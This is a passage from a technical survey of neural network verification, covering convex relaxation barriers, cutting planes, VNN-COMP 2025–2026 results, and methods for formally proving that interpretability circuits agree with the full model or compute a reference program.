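The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a ReLU as a function of its single input t. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) examines how much verifiers would gain from using this relaxation as well as possible. It brings the existing verifiers based on linear programming into one framework and solves the best relaxation in that framework exactly, in experiments that took more than 22 years of processor time.

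An attack finds counterexamples for some images and a verifier proves robustness for others, leaving the rest undecided. Salman and colleagues found that solving the relaxation exactly did not significantly reduce the number of undecided small images, whether networks were trained normally or for robustness. They concluded that the whole class of methods probably faces an inherent barrier that faster optimisation within the class could not remove.

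The barrier also applies to the running example, where no choice of slopes can improve on −0.51 without a split or information that connects the two neurons.

A neuron's input t is a weighted sum of several numbers, and relaxing the ReLU as a function of all of them can improve single-neuron relaxations slightly further. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops such a relaxation, which is tighter than the triangle without combining neurons. Its fast algorithm proved more than the best possible method limited by the barrier. In the running example, this gains very little. The tightest upper bound on ReLU(x − y) over the square is the smaller of x and 1 − y. Using it and the corresponding bound for the other neuron narrows the range of d only to between −0.505 and 0.49.

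### Cutting planes and groups of neurons

The missing information in the example is that the two neurons rise and fall almost together. Since q = p + 0.02x, and a ReLU never rises faster than its input,

ReLU(p) ≤ ReLU(q) ≤ ReLU(p) + 0.02x.

Adding these two inequalities to the linear program gives −0.02 ≤ d ≤ 0 without a split. The added inequalities are cutting planes, which are linear constraints that rule out some false behaviours but no true ones.

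Finding useful cuts automatically is harder. GCP-CROWN extends bound propagation to handle arbitrary cuts, which may come from a mixed-integer solver. BICCOS derives cuts from the branch-and-bound search itself. Zhou and colleagues report results on oval22, a set of image-robustness problems on which at most 29 properties could hold. β-CROWN proved 20 properties, BICCOS 25, and BICCOS with clipping 27. The average time per proof rose from 29 to 46 seconds.

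Multi-neuron relaxations derive such relations systematically. They compute the smallest convex set that contains all the joint inputs and outputs of a group of neurons in the same layer. For the example's two neurons, this gives the exact answer, because the difference d is a linear function of the two outputs, and a linear function has the same minimum and maximum over a set as over the smallest convex set around it. The computation required grows quickly with the size of the group, so practical methods use small groups.

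### Functions that relaxations cannot analyse exactly

Many networks can compute the same function, and a relaxation may work better on some than on others. Another way around the barrier may therefore be to choose a network for which the relaxation is exact.

Baader and colleagues study when this is possible. They call the analysis of a network precise if, for every box of inputs, the relaxation gives exactly the true minimum and maximum of the output. They then ask which piecewise-linear functions have at least one ReLU network with a precise analysis. With a single input, the answer depends on the relaxation:

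| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Yes | No | No |
| DeepPoly/CROWN | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Multi-neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Mirman and colleagues proved the negative result for intervals in 2022. For example, they showed that no ReLU network for |x| is precise under interval analysis. On the range from −1 to 1, the output of the obvious network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), lies between 0 and 1, but interval analysis only bounds it between 0 and 2. The triangle relaxation is precise for this network because its upper bounds on the two ReLUs, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, add up to 1.

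The positive results do not extend to functions of several inputs. Baader and colleagues prove that no single-neuron relaxation can handle all functions that are both convex and monotone. Their counterexample is max(x, y), the reference program of the running example. No finite ReLU network computes it in a way that makes the triangle relaxation precise. For the usual network, y + ReLU(x − y), the relaxation's upper bound on the unit square is (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), where the maximum is 1. They find the impossibility result surprising because a monotone function is trivial to bound on a box by evaluating it at the lowest and highest corners.

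The theorem concerns whether a single pass can give exact bounds on every box, so it does not rule out proving the maximum network correct by splitting. It also does not rule out nearly exact bounds. Baader and others proved in 2020 that for any continuous function on a bounded, closed domain and any ε > 0, some ReLU network has interval bounds within ε of the function's true range on every box. But such a network has to be built for the purpose, while anyone verifying a trained circuit has to work with the weights that training produced.

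Multi-neuron relaxations turn out to have a barrier of their own. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, consider the strongest possible relaxation that works layer by layer, one that treats all the neurons in a layer together. They give an example with inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

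and the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The first layer can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the point halfway between them, (1, 1). At every point it can produce, the final output is at least 1. Any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains (1, 1), where the final output would be 0. So no convex relaxation of this kind can prove a lower bound above 0.

Mao and colleagues prove that this error can be arbitrarily large, meaning that for any number T there is a network whose lower bound is too low by at least T. The result also holds for relaxations that combine any fixed number of layers, and for networks with sigmoid or tanh neurons.

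Multi-neuron relaxations still have a theoretical advantage. Every continuous piecewise-linear function, with any number of inputs, can be computed by some network that a layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly. Adding polynomially many suitable neurons to an existing network produces such a network. Mao and colleagues show this for the maximum of d numbers between 0 and 1, where the size of the group that the relaxation has to consider does not grow with d. They also get exact bounds by dividing the input domain into convex pieces, as branch-and-bound does, and multi-neuron relaxations need fewer pieces than single-neuron ones.

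### Exponentials, products and softmax

Straight lines can also enclose functions that are not piecewise linear. The exponential function curves upwards, so a tangent lies below it and a chord above it. For t between −1 and 1,

1 + t ≤ eᵗ ≤ 1.543 + 1.175t.

For a product xy, the bounds come from multiplying out inequalities such as (x − a)(y − c) ≥ 0, where a and c are the lowest values of x and y. On the unit square, the four inequalities of this type give

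max(0, x + y − 1) ≤ xy ≤ min(x, y).

At the centre of the square these bounds are 0 and 0.5, and the true product is 0.25.

Softmax combines exponentials with a sum and a division. A verifier can bound these operations one at a time or treat softmax as a whole. Each attention weight rises with its own score and falls when any other score rises. If score j lies between lⱼ and uⱼ, the lowest possible value of weight i is therefore

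exp(lᵢ) / (exp(lᵢ) + Σ exp(uⱼ)), where the sum is over all j other than i.

With two positions whose scores lie between 0 and 1, each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73.

The next step in an attention head multiplies these weights by values and adds the results. If both values are 1, the true result is 1, because the weights always add up to 1. But interval arithmetic treats the two weights as unrelated and gives a range from 0.54 to 1.46. Adding the constraint that the weights sum to 1 would remove this error, but ignoring other dependencies can cause similar errors. For example, both scores may depend on the same query, just as p and q both depend on x and y.

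Branching also has to change. A ReLU is naturally split at zero because it is linear on both sides. For a general function, Zhou and colleagues describe splits of the form z ≤ s and z ≥ s, where the verifier also has to choose the point s. α,β-CROWN uses a method called GenBaB for this. In the product example, splitting the range of x at 0.5 halves the largest gap between the bounds, from 0.5 to 0.25. The product is still curved on both halves, so more splits reduce the error but never remove it. Enough splits can prove a property that holds with some margin, but the search may never end if the property holds with exact equality somewhere.

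Clipping also works with these splits. On small vision transformers, it raised the share of images α,β-CROWN could verify from 59% to 61% and cut the average time from 22 to 11 seconds.

### Where the tools stand

The team behind α,β-CROWN won the annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, every year from 2021 to 2026. Wyllie (2024) reported the fourth win in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*. Researchers have also used the tool to compare circuits with the models they come from.

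*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports results for seven tools. The regular track had 16 benchmarks, each of which at least half of the participants had voted to include, and the extended track had nine. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, so the maximum in the regular track was 1,600. α,β-CROWN scored 1,567, NeuralSAT 1,430 and PyRAT 1,228. The best tools seemed to be converging on a design that combines linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch-and-bound.

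The July 2026 competition was larger. According to Ladner and colleagues, eleven teams entered 13 tools, and the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. These were the leading scores, out of 2,400:

| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
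| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 1,639 | 998 |

A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a new verifier, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines most of the methods described so far, including star sets, mixed-integer programming, optimised slopes and branch-and-bound on a GPU. In the regular track, the organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck and one from α,β-CROWN.

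Another entrant, SuperSimple, does not use branch-and-bound, so its results show roughly how much the technique contributes. It looks for a counterexample with a standard attack, tries CROWN and α-CROWN once each, and stops if they fail. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the leaders, but proved only 544 properties. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of splitting, because the designers of several image benchmarks had removed the problems that CROWN could already solve.

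The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest is the image classifier VGG-16, for which α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties. These are local: some change a few pixels of one image and others change every pixel slightly. The benchmarks that go beyond local robustness are the more relevant ones for circuits:

| Benchmark | What the verifier has to prove | Inputs | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
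|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | An aircraft controller stays within a margin of a given linear function | 4 | 203,000 | 60 of 60 |
| NN4Sys | Predictions have a bounded error, or rise with the input | 1–308 | 33,000–37 million | 194 of 194 |
| ACAS Xu | Rules for collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Cersyve | A safety condition holds in every state of a controlled system | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 of 12 |
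| LSNC-ReLU | A controller is stable in a region of states | 6 | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| TLL Verify Bench | The output stays above or below a given number on a square | 2 | 17,000–67 million | 32 of 32 |
| SAT ReLU | A logical formula has no solution | 2–100 | 100–35,000 | 100 of 100 |
| ml4acopf | Predictions for a power grid nearly satisfy its physical constraints | 22–402 | 4,000–680,000 | 68 of 69 |

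"Solved" means that the tool either proved the property or found a counterexample. For ACAS Xu, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. In 2017, Reluplex took about 110 hours for 41 of them.

LinearizeNN comes closest to a functional specification. It has a reference program, a tolerance and a continuous domain, although the program is only a linear function and each problem covers one region of the domain. Nine of the 13 tools solved every problem in it. Most of the other benchmarks in the table have few inputs or use small networks. SAT ReLU has up to 100 inputs and encodes formulas in much the same way as the hardness proof by Sälzer and Lange, so it should quickly become harder if the formulas grow.

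Two new benchmarks in the extended track use features new in VNN-LIB 2.0. One, "isomorphic", appears to compare ACAS Xu networks that have the same structure but different weights. α,β-CROWN proved 46 of its 50 properties and found counterexamples to the rest. The other benchmark concerns monotonicity, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50 of its properties.

Some local robustness problems remain hard. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 problems in a benchmark of image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen had trained to be easy to certify. In a larger test with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, it timed out on 5% of 60,000 problems, and on 14% of those for one of the networks.

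Transformers are harder to verify relative to their size. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers, three attention heads and about 70,000 parameters. To make them easier to verify, their designers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is linear after training. The properties allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties, and Vibecheck proved 111.

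A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties. Under the rules, a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the designers had already removed the images for which a strong attack found one. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score here is weak evidence that all 200 hold.

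## Proving that a circuit agrees with the whole model

Researchers usually judge a circuit's faithfulness by comparing it with the full model on sampled inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead use the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove faithfulness for every input in a continuous region. They also use the same kind of check to guide their search for small circuits.

### Agreement for every input in a region

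Let M(z) be the full model's output on input z, and let C(z | a) be the circuit's output when the activations outside it take the values a. The region Z consists of small balls around a few chosen inputs. For a fixed patch a, such as all zeros, a circuit is input-robust with tolerance δ if

for all z in Z: |C(z | a) − M(z)| ≤ δ.

In the running example, g(x, y) = ReLU(0.98x − y) + ReLU(y), suppose the circuit keeps the second neuron and sets the first to zero. The circuit then differs from g by the first neuron's output. At (0.5, 0.2) the difference is 0.29, so the circuit passes a test at that point with a tolerance of 0.3. But within the ball of radius 0.05 around that point, the difference reaches 0.389, at (0.55, 0.15), so the circuit is not input-robust on that ball. In the ball of the same radius around (0.3, 0.8), the first neuron is always inactive and the circuit agrees with g exactly.

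To check the property, Hadad and colleagues build a product network from the full model and the patched circuit, which share one input.

### Agreement for every patch the model can produce

A proof with a zero patch inherits the usual objection that zero is an arbitrary value. The second property therefore keeps the input fixed at x and varies the patch. Let a(z) be the activations outside the circuit when the full model runs on z. The circuit is patching-robust if, for each of the chosen inputs x,

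for all z in Z: |C(x | a(z)) − M(x)| ≤ δ.

The product network for this query has two inputs, z and x. The full model runs on z, and extra connections copy the activations of components outside the circuit into a second branch, where the circuit runs on x. The verifier varies only z and compares the circuit's output with M(x), a constant computed in advance.

For the same one-neuron circuit at (0.5, 0.2), the first neuron's output is 0.29 at the centre and ranges from 0.191 to 0.389 in the ball of radius 0.05. Patching in any value from this range changes the circuit's output by at most 0.099. The circuit is therefore patching-robust with a tolerance of 0.1, although zero patching gives an error of 0.29. The results differ because the first neuron contributes a lot to the output, but nearly the same amount throughout the ball.

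If the ball shrinks to the single point x, the patch supplies the values the model would have computed anyway. Every circuit then passes, including one with no components. A proof of patching robustness therefore means little unless the region is large enough for the patched activations to vary.

A stricter condition combines the two properties by varying the input over Z and the patch over a second region Z′:

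for all z in Z and z′ in Z′: |C(z | a(z′)) − M(z)| ≤ δ.

This takes a product network with three branches: one to produce the patch, one for the model's own output and one for the circuit.

### Experiments on four image networks

The experiments used four small networks from the verification literature. The MNIST network classifies handwritten digits and has layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons. The other three are convolutional, and their components are filters, each of which detects one pattern across the whole image. One classifies photographs (CIFAR-10), one classifies German traffic signs (GTSRB), and one helps steer a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet).

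For each network, Hadad and colleagues drew at least 100 batches of three test images and searched for a separate circuit for each batch. The three images in a batch came from the same class, and the network had classified them correctly. TaxiNet outputs a number instead of a class, so for that network they chose images on which its error was small.

The search starts with the full network and goes through its components from the last layers to the first. It tries removing each one and makes the removal permanent if the remaining circuit still agrees with the model. In the sampling version, "agrees" means on the three images. In the verified version, it means that α,β-CROWN has proved agreement for every image in the balls around them, with a limit of 45 seconds per query. Both versions use zero patching and compare only the logit of the correct class, or TaxiNet's single output. Afterwards,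 the verifier checked the finished circuits over the same balls. These are the average results for input robustness, where ε is the radius of each ball:

| Network | Components | ε | δ | Size, sampling | Robust, sampling | Size, verified | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 2.0 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
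| GTSRB | 48 | 0.001 | 5.0 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

The sampling search took less than half a second. All the verified circuits were robust by construction, because their search removes a component only when it can prove the removal safe. Most circuits that agreed with the model on three images disagreed with it on inputs very close to those images. The verified circuits avoided this by keeping about one to three extra components on average. However, three images are a weak test, and a search that also sampled points inside the balls might have done better.

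For patching robustness, the comparison was with circuits that the search found using zero patches or average activations:

| Network | ε | δ | Zero patch: size, robust | Mean patch: size, robust | Verified: size, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.5 | 20.0, 58.0% | 19.2, 55.7% | 17.0, 12 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 65.1, 46.4% | 64.1, 33.3% | 65.6, 90 min |
| GTSRB | 0.005 | 2.0 | 32.7, 38.0% | 33.4, 40.5% | 34.3, 48 min |
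| TaxiNet | 0.01 | 0.92 | 5.8, 57.1% | 5.4, 63.3% | 5.4, 3 min |

All the verified circuits were again robust. The percentages leave out cases where the final check timed out, which were at most 5% in the first experiment but 31% for CIFAR-10 in the second. On MNIST, the verified circuits were smaller than the others, probably because patches from nearby images stay close to the true activations, as in the example with g. When the radius of the patching region rose from 0.005 to 0.05, the average verified circuit grew from 11 neurons to 23.

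### How much these proofs cover

The proofs cover only small balls of inputs. As the radius ε increases, the circuits quickly grow to include most of the network, so the proof mostly compares the network with itself. With ε = 0.05 on MNIST, an input-robust circuit needed 28.8 of the 34 neurons on average, and none of the sampling-based circuits was robust. For TaxiNet, doubling ε to 0.01 left 7.9 of the 8 filters in the circuit.

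The measure of agreement is also lenient. Suppose the model gives the correct class a logit of 5 and another class 4, while the circuit gives them 4 and 6. The correct class's logit has changed by only 1, within the tolerance of 2, but the circuit predicts the wrong class. Hadad and colleagues tried two other measures on MNIST. When all ten logits had to stay within 4 of the model's, verified circuits needed 28.1 neurons. When the correct class had to stay ahead of the original runner-up by at least half the original margin, verified circuits needed only 12.0 neurons, and 73% of the sampling-based circuits were robust.

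Each circuit is also specific to one batch of three images. Each digit had ten batches and therefore ten circuits, and no proof covers a single circuit for recognising a 3 on all images of a 3. Such a proof would have to cover a much larger domain, and the results for larger balls suggest that the circuit would need most of this network.

These proofs establish that the circuit is faithful to the model, not that the model is correct. The batches contained only correctly classified images, but the proofs would still hold if the model misclassified images close to them.

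### Four kinds of minimality

A circuit that contains nearly the whole network explains little, so researchers want small ones. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal" with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It combines six nodes by exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕), which returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
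- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅ because the values in each pair are equal, so the network returns x₂. Removing a node sets it to 0. A circuit is faithful here if it returns x₂ for all four possible inputs.

| Kind | Requirement, besides being faithful | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is some component whose removal breaks the circuit | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
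| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The circuit with v₁, v₂ and v₃ shows why local minimality can mislead. Removing v₂ alone leaves x₂ ⊕ x₁, which is wrong, but removing both v₂ and v₃ leaves v₁, which is right. The circuit with v₂ and v₄ is also correct, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Neither of its nodes can be removed, but it is still twice as large as necessary because v₁ alone is enough.

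The paper's example of a circuit that is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal consists of nodes v₁ to v₅. This example is wrong, because removing any one of those five nodes changes the output, so the circuit is also locally minimal. The full set of six nodes is a valid example because removing v₆ doesn't change the output.

### Monotonicity and greedy removal

A search that removes one component at a time can stop at a circuit that is larger than necessary. In the XOR network, it removes v₆ and then stops with five nodes, whatever order it tries them in, although v₁ alone would be enough. Going through the nodes again does not help, because shrinking the circuit further requires removing two nodes at once.

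If faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit always leaves it faithful, one pass of greedy removal ends in a subset-minimal circuit. To see why, suppose the final circuit C contained a smaller faithful circuit C′, and let c be a component in C but not in C′. When the search tested c, the rest of the current circuit still contained all of C′. That remainder was faithful by monotonicity, so the search would have removed c.

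XOR breaks monotonicity because v₁ alone is faithful but v₁ and v₂ together are not. Some criteria used for language models have similar problems. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* analyses the criteria from a well-known study of GPT-2 Small, which found a circuit for identifying the indirect object of a sentence (IOI). Under those criteria, removing components can make an incomplete circuit complete, and a circuit that counts as minimal can contain a smaller one that also qualifies.

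Hadad and colleagues prove that their combined condition is monotonic under two assumptions. The patching region Z′ must contain the input region Z, and the reachable activations must be closed under concatenation. The second assumption means that if one input produces certain values in some components, and another input produces certain values in others, then some single input in Z′ produces them all. Adding a component to the circuit replaces its patched value with a computed one. Under these assumptions, the patch could already have supplied the computed value, so the larger circuit can't produce any output that the smaller one couldn't.

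The second assumption is very strong. On the unit square, the first neuron of g can output 0.98 and the second can output 1, but no input produces both. In a network with several layers, the first layer's values determine the second layer's, so first-layer values from one image cannot occur with second-layer values from another unless the second layer is constant over the region. As stated, the theorem therefore does not apply to ordinary networks with several layers, including those in the experiments. The proofs of faithfulness do not depend on it, but the guarantee that greedy removal ends in a subset-minimal circuit does.

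### Blocking sets and the smallest circuit

Subset-minimal circuits can still be larger than necessary. To find the smallest faithful circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are groups of components such that every faithful circuit contains at least one component from the group. If faithfulness is monotonic, these are exactly the groups whose removal from the full model breaks faithfulness. If a faithful circuit contained no component from such a group, we could add every other component outside the group and the circuit would stay faithful. But that circuit would be the full model without the group, which is unfaithful.

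Every faithful circuit therefore contains at least one member of every blocking set. Conversely, any collection of components with a member from every blocking set is a faithful circuit. If it were not, the components outside it would form a blocking set with no member in the collection. The smallest faithful circuit is therefore a minimum hitting set, which is the smallest collection that shares a member with every blocking set. For example, if removing a breaks faithfulness, and so does removing b and c together, then every faithful circuit contains a and at least one of b and c.

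Finding a minimum hitting set is NP-complete, but existing solvers often handle it well. The algorithm tests groups of one, two and three components, in parallel if possible, and passes the blocking sets it finds to a solver. The size of the minimum hitting set is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit, even if the list of blocking sets is incomplete. If the hitting set passes verification, it is the smallest possible faithful circuit.

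Hadad and colleagues tried this on 50 MNIST images, one at a time, with the combined condition, using ε = 0.01 for inputs and 0.012 for patches. Each image required thousands of queries, because there are 6,579 groups of at most three among 34 neurons. Some greedy circuits matched the lower bound. They excluded one case in which the method returned an empty circuit because the condition held with every component patched.

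Without monotonicity, the lower bound can be far too high. In the XOR network, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ from the full set breaks faithfulness, so the algorithm would treat each as a blocking set and give a lower bound of five nodes, although the smallest faithful circuit has only one.

### The complexity of finding circuits

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how hard finding a circuit must be for any algorithm. One of its central problems is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that, on its own, gives the same output as the full network.

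Finding a circuit that matches the network on just one input is NP-complete, and a single run is enough to check a proposed circuit. If the circuit must match on every possible input, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class generally thought to be harder than NP. Even checking one proposed circuit then requires a proof that it agrees with the network everywhere. The method of Hadad and colleagues also combines a search with proofs, since each step of its search requires one, but it covers a smaller domain.

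Adolfi and colleagues also show that the problem remains hard even for shallow networks, and that finding a circuit of nearly the smallest size is hard under all five notions of approximation they consider. Researchers can translate NP-complete problems into logical formulas and use well-developed solvers, but they cannot do this for the version that covers all inputs.

A quasi-minimal circuit is a faithful circuit with at least one component whose removal breaks faithfulness. Finding one for a single input takes only polynomial time. The full network is faithful and the empty circuit normally is not, so removing components in a fixed order must break faithfulness at some step. A binary search finds such a step in about six tests for 34 neurons, compared with 34 tests for one pass of greedy removal. The circuit just before that step may be large, but the search identifies one component that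 is essential to it.

Adolfi and colleagues think this helps to explain the mixed results of circuit discovery in practice. Popular methods run in polynomial time, so they are unlikely to solve the hard versions in general, but they are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Such circuits can contain many unnecessary parts and can disagree with the model on inputs outside the test set. The hardness results are for the worst case, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this.

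### Certificates for stability and for copied blocks

Two other projects also certify circuits or parts of models, but they guarantee different things. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that changing a few examples in a dataset can change the circuit an algorithm finds. Its method deletes each example with a probability of 60%, runs the algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit only if the results give enough statistical confidence that the algorithm would select it in more than 95% of such runs.

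The certificate concerns these selections. For each component that the method has definitely included or excluded, the decision should survive a limited number of additions, deletions or replacements in the dataset, with 99.9% confidence. The limit depends on the deletion probability and the 95% threshold:

r = ⌊ln(1.5 − 0.95) / ln 0.6⌋ = ⌊1.17⌋ = 1.

The theorem in the March preprint covers fewer than r edits, so for r = 1 it covers none, although the argument behind it allows one. That argument also shows only that the majority vote stays the same. After one replacement, a component's share of the votes could fall from 95% to 55%, which is still a majority but is below the threshold for inclusion, so the component could drop out of the circuit.

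The certificate does not prove that the circuit agrees with the model, and in these experiments the two often disagree. Anani and colleagues found circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-101, an image classifier. On images of its own class, the average circuit was right 96% of the time in the best setting, compared with 81% for the full model. On images of other classes, the circuit was right 1% of the time and the model 83%. A circuit this specific to one class may be useful, but it does not reproduce the model's general behaviour. The version presented at the ICML conference in July, also called *Certified Circuits*, adds experiments on a vision transformer and GPT-2. It reports up to 56% higher accuracy and up to 80% fewer components than uncertified circuits. These gains were measured in experiments, and the certificate does not guarantee them.

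*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) certifies agreement statistically, using confidence intervals for a circuit's fidelity under a chosen distribution of interventions. One test of the method used indirect object identification (IOI) circuits in GPT-2 Small.

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) certifies whole transformer blocks, each consisting of an attention layer and an MLP. The method copies a block's weights into a standard format, uses a separate program to run the copy on a set of prompts, and records how far the copy's outputs are from the original's. A certificate contains these measurements and hashes of the files, so anyone can repeat the calculation. A block counts as certified if, for example, the copy's output error is at most 0.01 on at least 94% of tokens and replacing the block with the copy barely changes the model's loss.

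The copy is not a circuit in the usual sense, because the method doesn't remove or simplify anything. Any error comes from numerical differences between two programs that perform the same calculation. The certificate shows that the copy was accurate on the recorded prompts, and Andric states that it doesn't cover any others. For TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, the larger of the two prompt sets contained ten prompts with 251 tokens in total.

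BlockCert also includes a real proof, checked by the proof assistant Lean, about how errors accumulate. Suppose each copied block i is within εᵢ of the original for every input, and both versions have Lipschitz constant Lᵢ. With two blocks, the final outputs differ by at most

ε₁L₂ + ε₂,

because the second block can multiply the first block's error by up to L₂. With more blocks, each error is multiplied by the constants of all later blocks.

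The theorem needs error bounds that hold for every input, but the certificates give only the largest errors on the prompts. The size of the Lipschitz constants is also a problem. For the five TinyLlama blocks that Andric lists, the estimated upper bounds on these constants range from about 160,000 to 600,000. If all 22 blocks had a constant of 10⁵, the bound would multiply an error in the first block by 10¹⁰⁵. The largest error that Andric observed inside the copied model was about 2.13.

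## Proving that a circuit computes a given program

Somani's framework, first posted in May 2026 and revised in July, compares circuits in transformers with reference programs, which none of these certificates does. Somani applied it to a model with about 8,000 parameters and then, after rebuilding parts of the model, to one circuit in a transformer the size of GPT-2 Small.

### Four properties

Among a few candidate tokens, such as the two closing quotation marks, let d(x) be the one with the highest logit on prompt x, with every edge outside the circuit set to zero. For a domain D and a reference program P, the four properties are:

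| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | d(x) = P(x) for every x in D |
| Invariance | d(x) = d(x′) whenever x and x′ in D differ only in ways declared irrelevant |
| Edge necessity | For each edge, removing it changes d(x) for at least one x in D |
| Robustness | For every x in D, d(x) stays the same if each entry of the final residual vector changes by at most ε |

Equivalence usually implies invariance. In quote closing, P's output depends on the opening quotation mark and not on the words after it, so an equivalent circuit's output can't depend on those words either. Invariance is more useful when nobody can write P. Edge necessity applies to one edge at a time, so a smaller circuit may still exist, as in the XOR network.

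### The certified radius

Robustness has a short exact proof if the model has no final normalisation. Only the unembedding then lies between the final residual vector r and the logits, and the logit of token t is uₜ·r + bₜ. If the circuit chooses y, its lead over t is

m = (u_y − uₜ)·r + b_y − bₜ.

Adding a vector η to r changes this lead by (u_y − uₜ)·η. If each entry of η lies between −ε and ε, the worst choice gives every entry the size ε and the sign opposite to the corresponding entry of u_y − uₜ. The lead then falls by ε‖u_y − uₜ‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The choice of y therefore survives every allowed change exactly when m > ε‖u_y − uₜ‖₁ for every other candidate t. The certified radius is the smallest value of

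m / ‖u_y − uₜ‖₁

over those candidates.

For example, let the residual vector be r = (0.3, 0.2, 0.1), with no biases, and let the unembedding vectors be (1, 0, 0.5) for the single quote and (0, 0.5, −0.5) for the double quote. The logits are 0.35 and 0.05, so the single quote leads by 0.3. The difference of the unembedding vectors is (1, −0.5, 1), which has L1 norm 2.5, so the radius is 0.3/2.5 = 0.12. Adding (−0.12, 0.12, −0.12) to r makes both logits 0.17, a tie.

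With two candidates, the divisor is the same for every prompt, so the radius is just the lead divided by a constant. The perturbation comes after all the attention layers and MLPs have run, so a large radius does not show that the answer would stay the same if the prompt changed.

### The 8,000-parameter model

Somani trained the small model on two tasks with a 32-token vocabulary. One was to close a quotation, and the other was to choose between a square and a curly closing bracket. The quote circuit had three edges and the bracket circuit had six. A solver proved all four properties for both circuits over the 128 prompts of each task, with ε = 0.01.

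This model used BandNorm, a piecewise-linear substitute for layer normalisation. When Somani trained the same architecture again, the verifier returned "unknown" for robustness on both tasks, even at ε = 0.001. For 64 of the 128 prompts in each task, the perturbation could cross from one linear piece of BandNorm to another, which the proof method could not handle. Somani found no perturbation that changed an answer. A version without normalisation passed verification at every radius tested, up to 0.01.

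The other obstacle was the product of queries and keys in attention. Somani replaced the query and key matrices of the circuit's heads with short programs that choose which positions to attend to based on the tokens and their order. For instance, a program could select the most recent quotation mark. Somani kept the value and output matrices, so each head is linear once the prompt is fixed. For quote closing, removing normalisation cut the encoding from about 113,000 constraints per edge to 66,000, and replacing the query and key matrices with programs cut it further to 31,000.

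Installing a program doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. After ordinary retraining, the small model gave the right answers again but no longer needed the programs. Somani had to add training penalties that made the model fail when the programs were removed.

### Building a circuit in a GPT-2-sized model

For the larger experiment, Somani trained a transformer with sparsemax attention and LeakyReLU neurons, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. Further training gradually turned its 25 layer normalisations into fixed linear maps, which could be merged into neighbouring weights. This raised the model's loss on web text by only 0.0087, to 3.2056.

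The search for circuits took three rounds. In each round, Somani selected a circuit on development prompts and tested it once on fresh ones, which then joined the development set for the next round. These were the results on fresh prompts:

| Development prompts | Fresh prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
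| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The first two bracket circuits made no mistakes on their development prompts, but both failed on fresh ones. The third passed, but it contained all 144 attention heads, and its 158 nodes equal the model's total count of heads, MLPs, input and output. The last quote circuit had 17 edges and made one mistake. A circuit with that error rate has about a 61% chance of passing a test of 256 random prompts.

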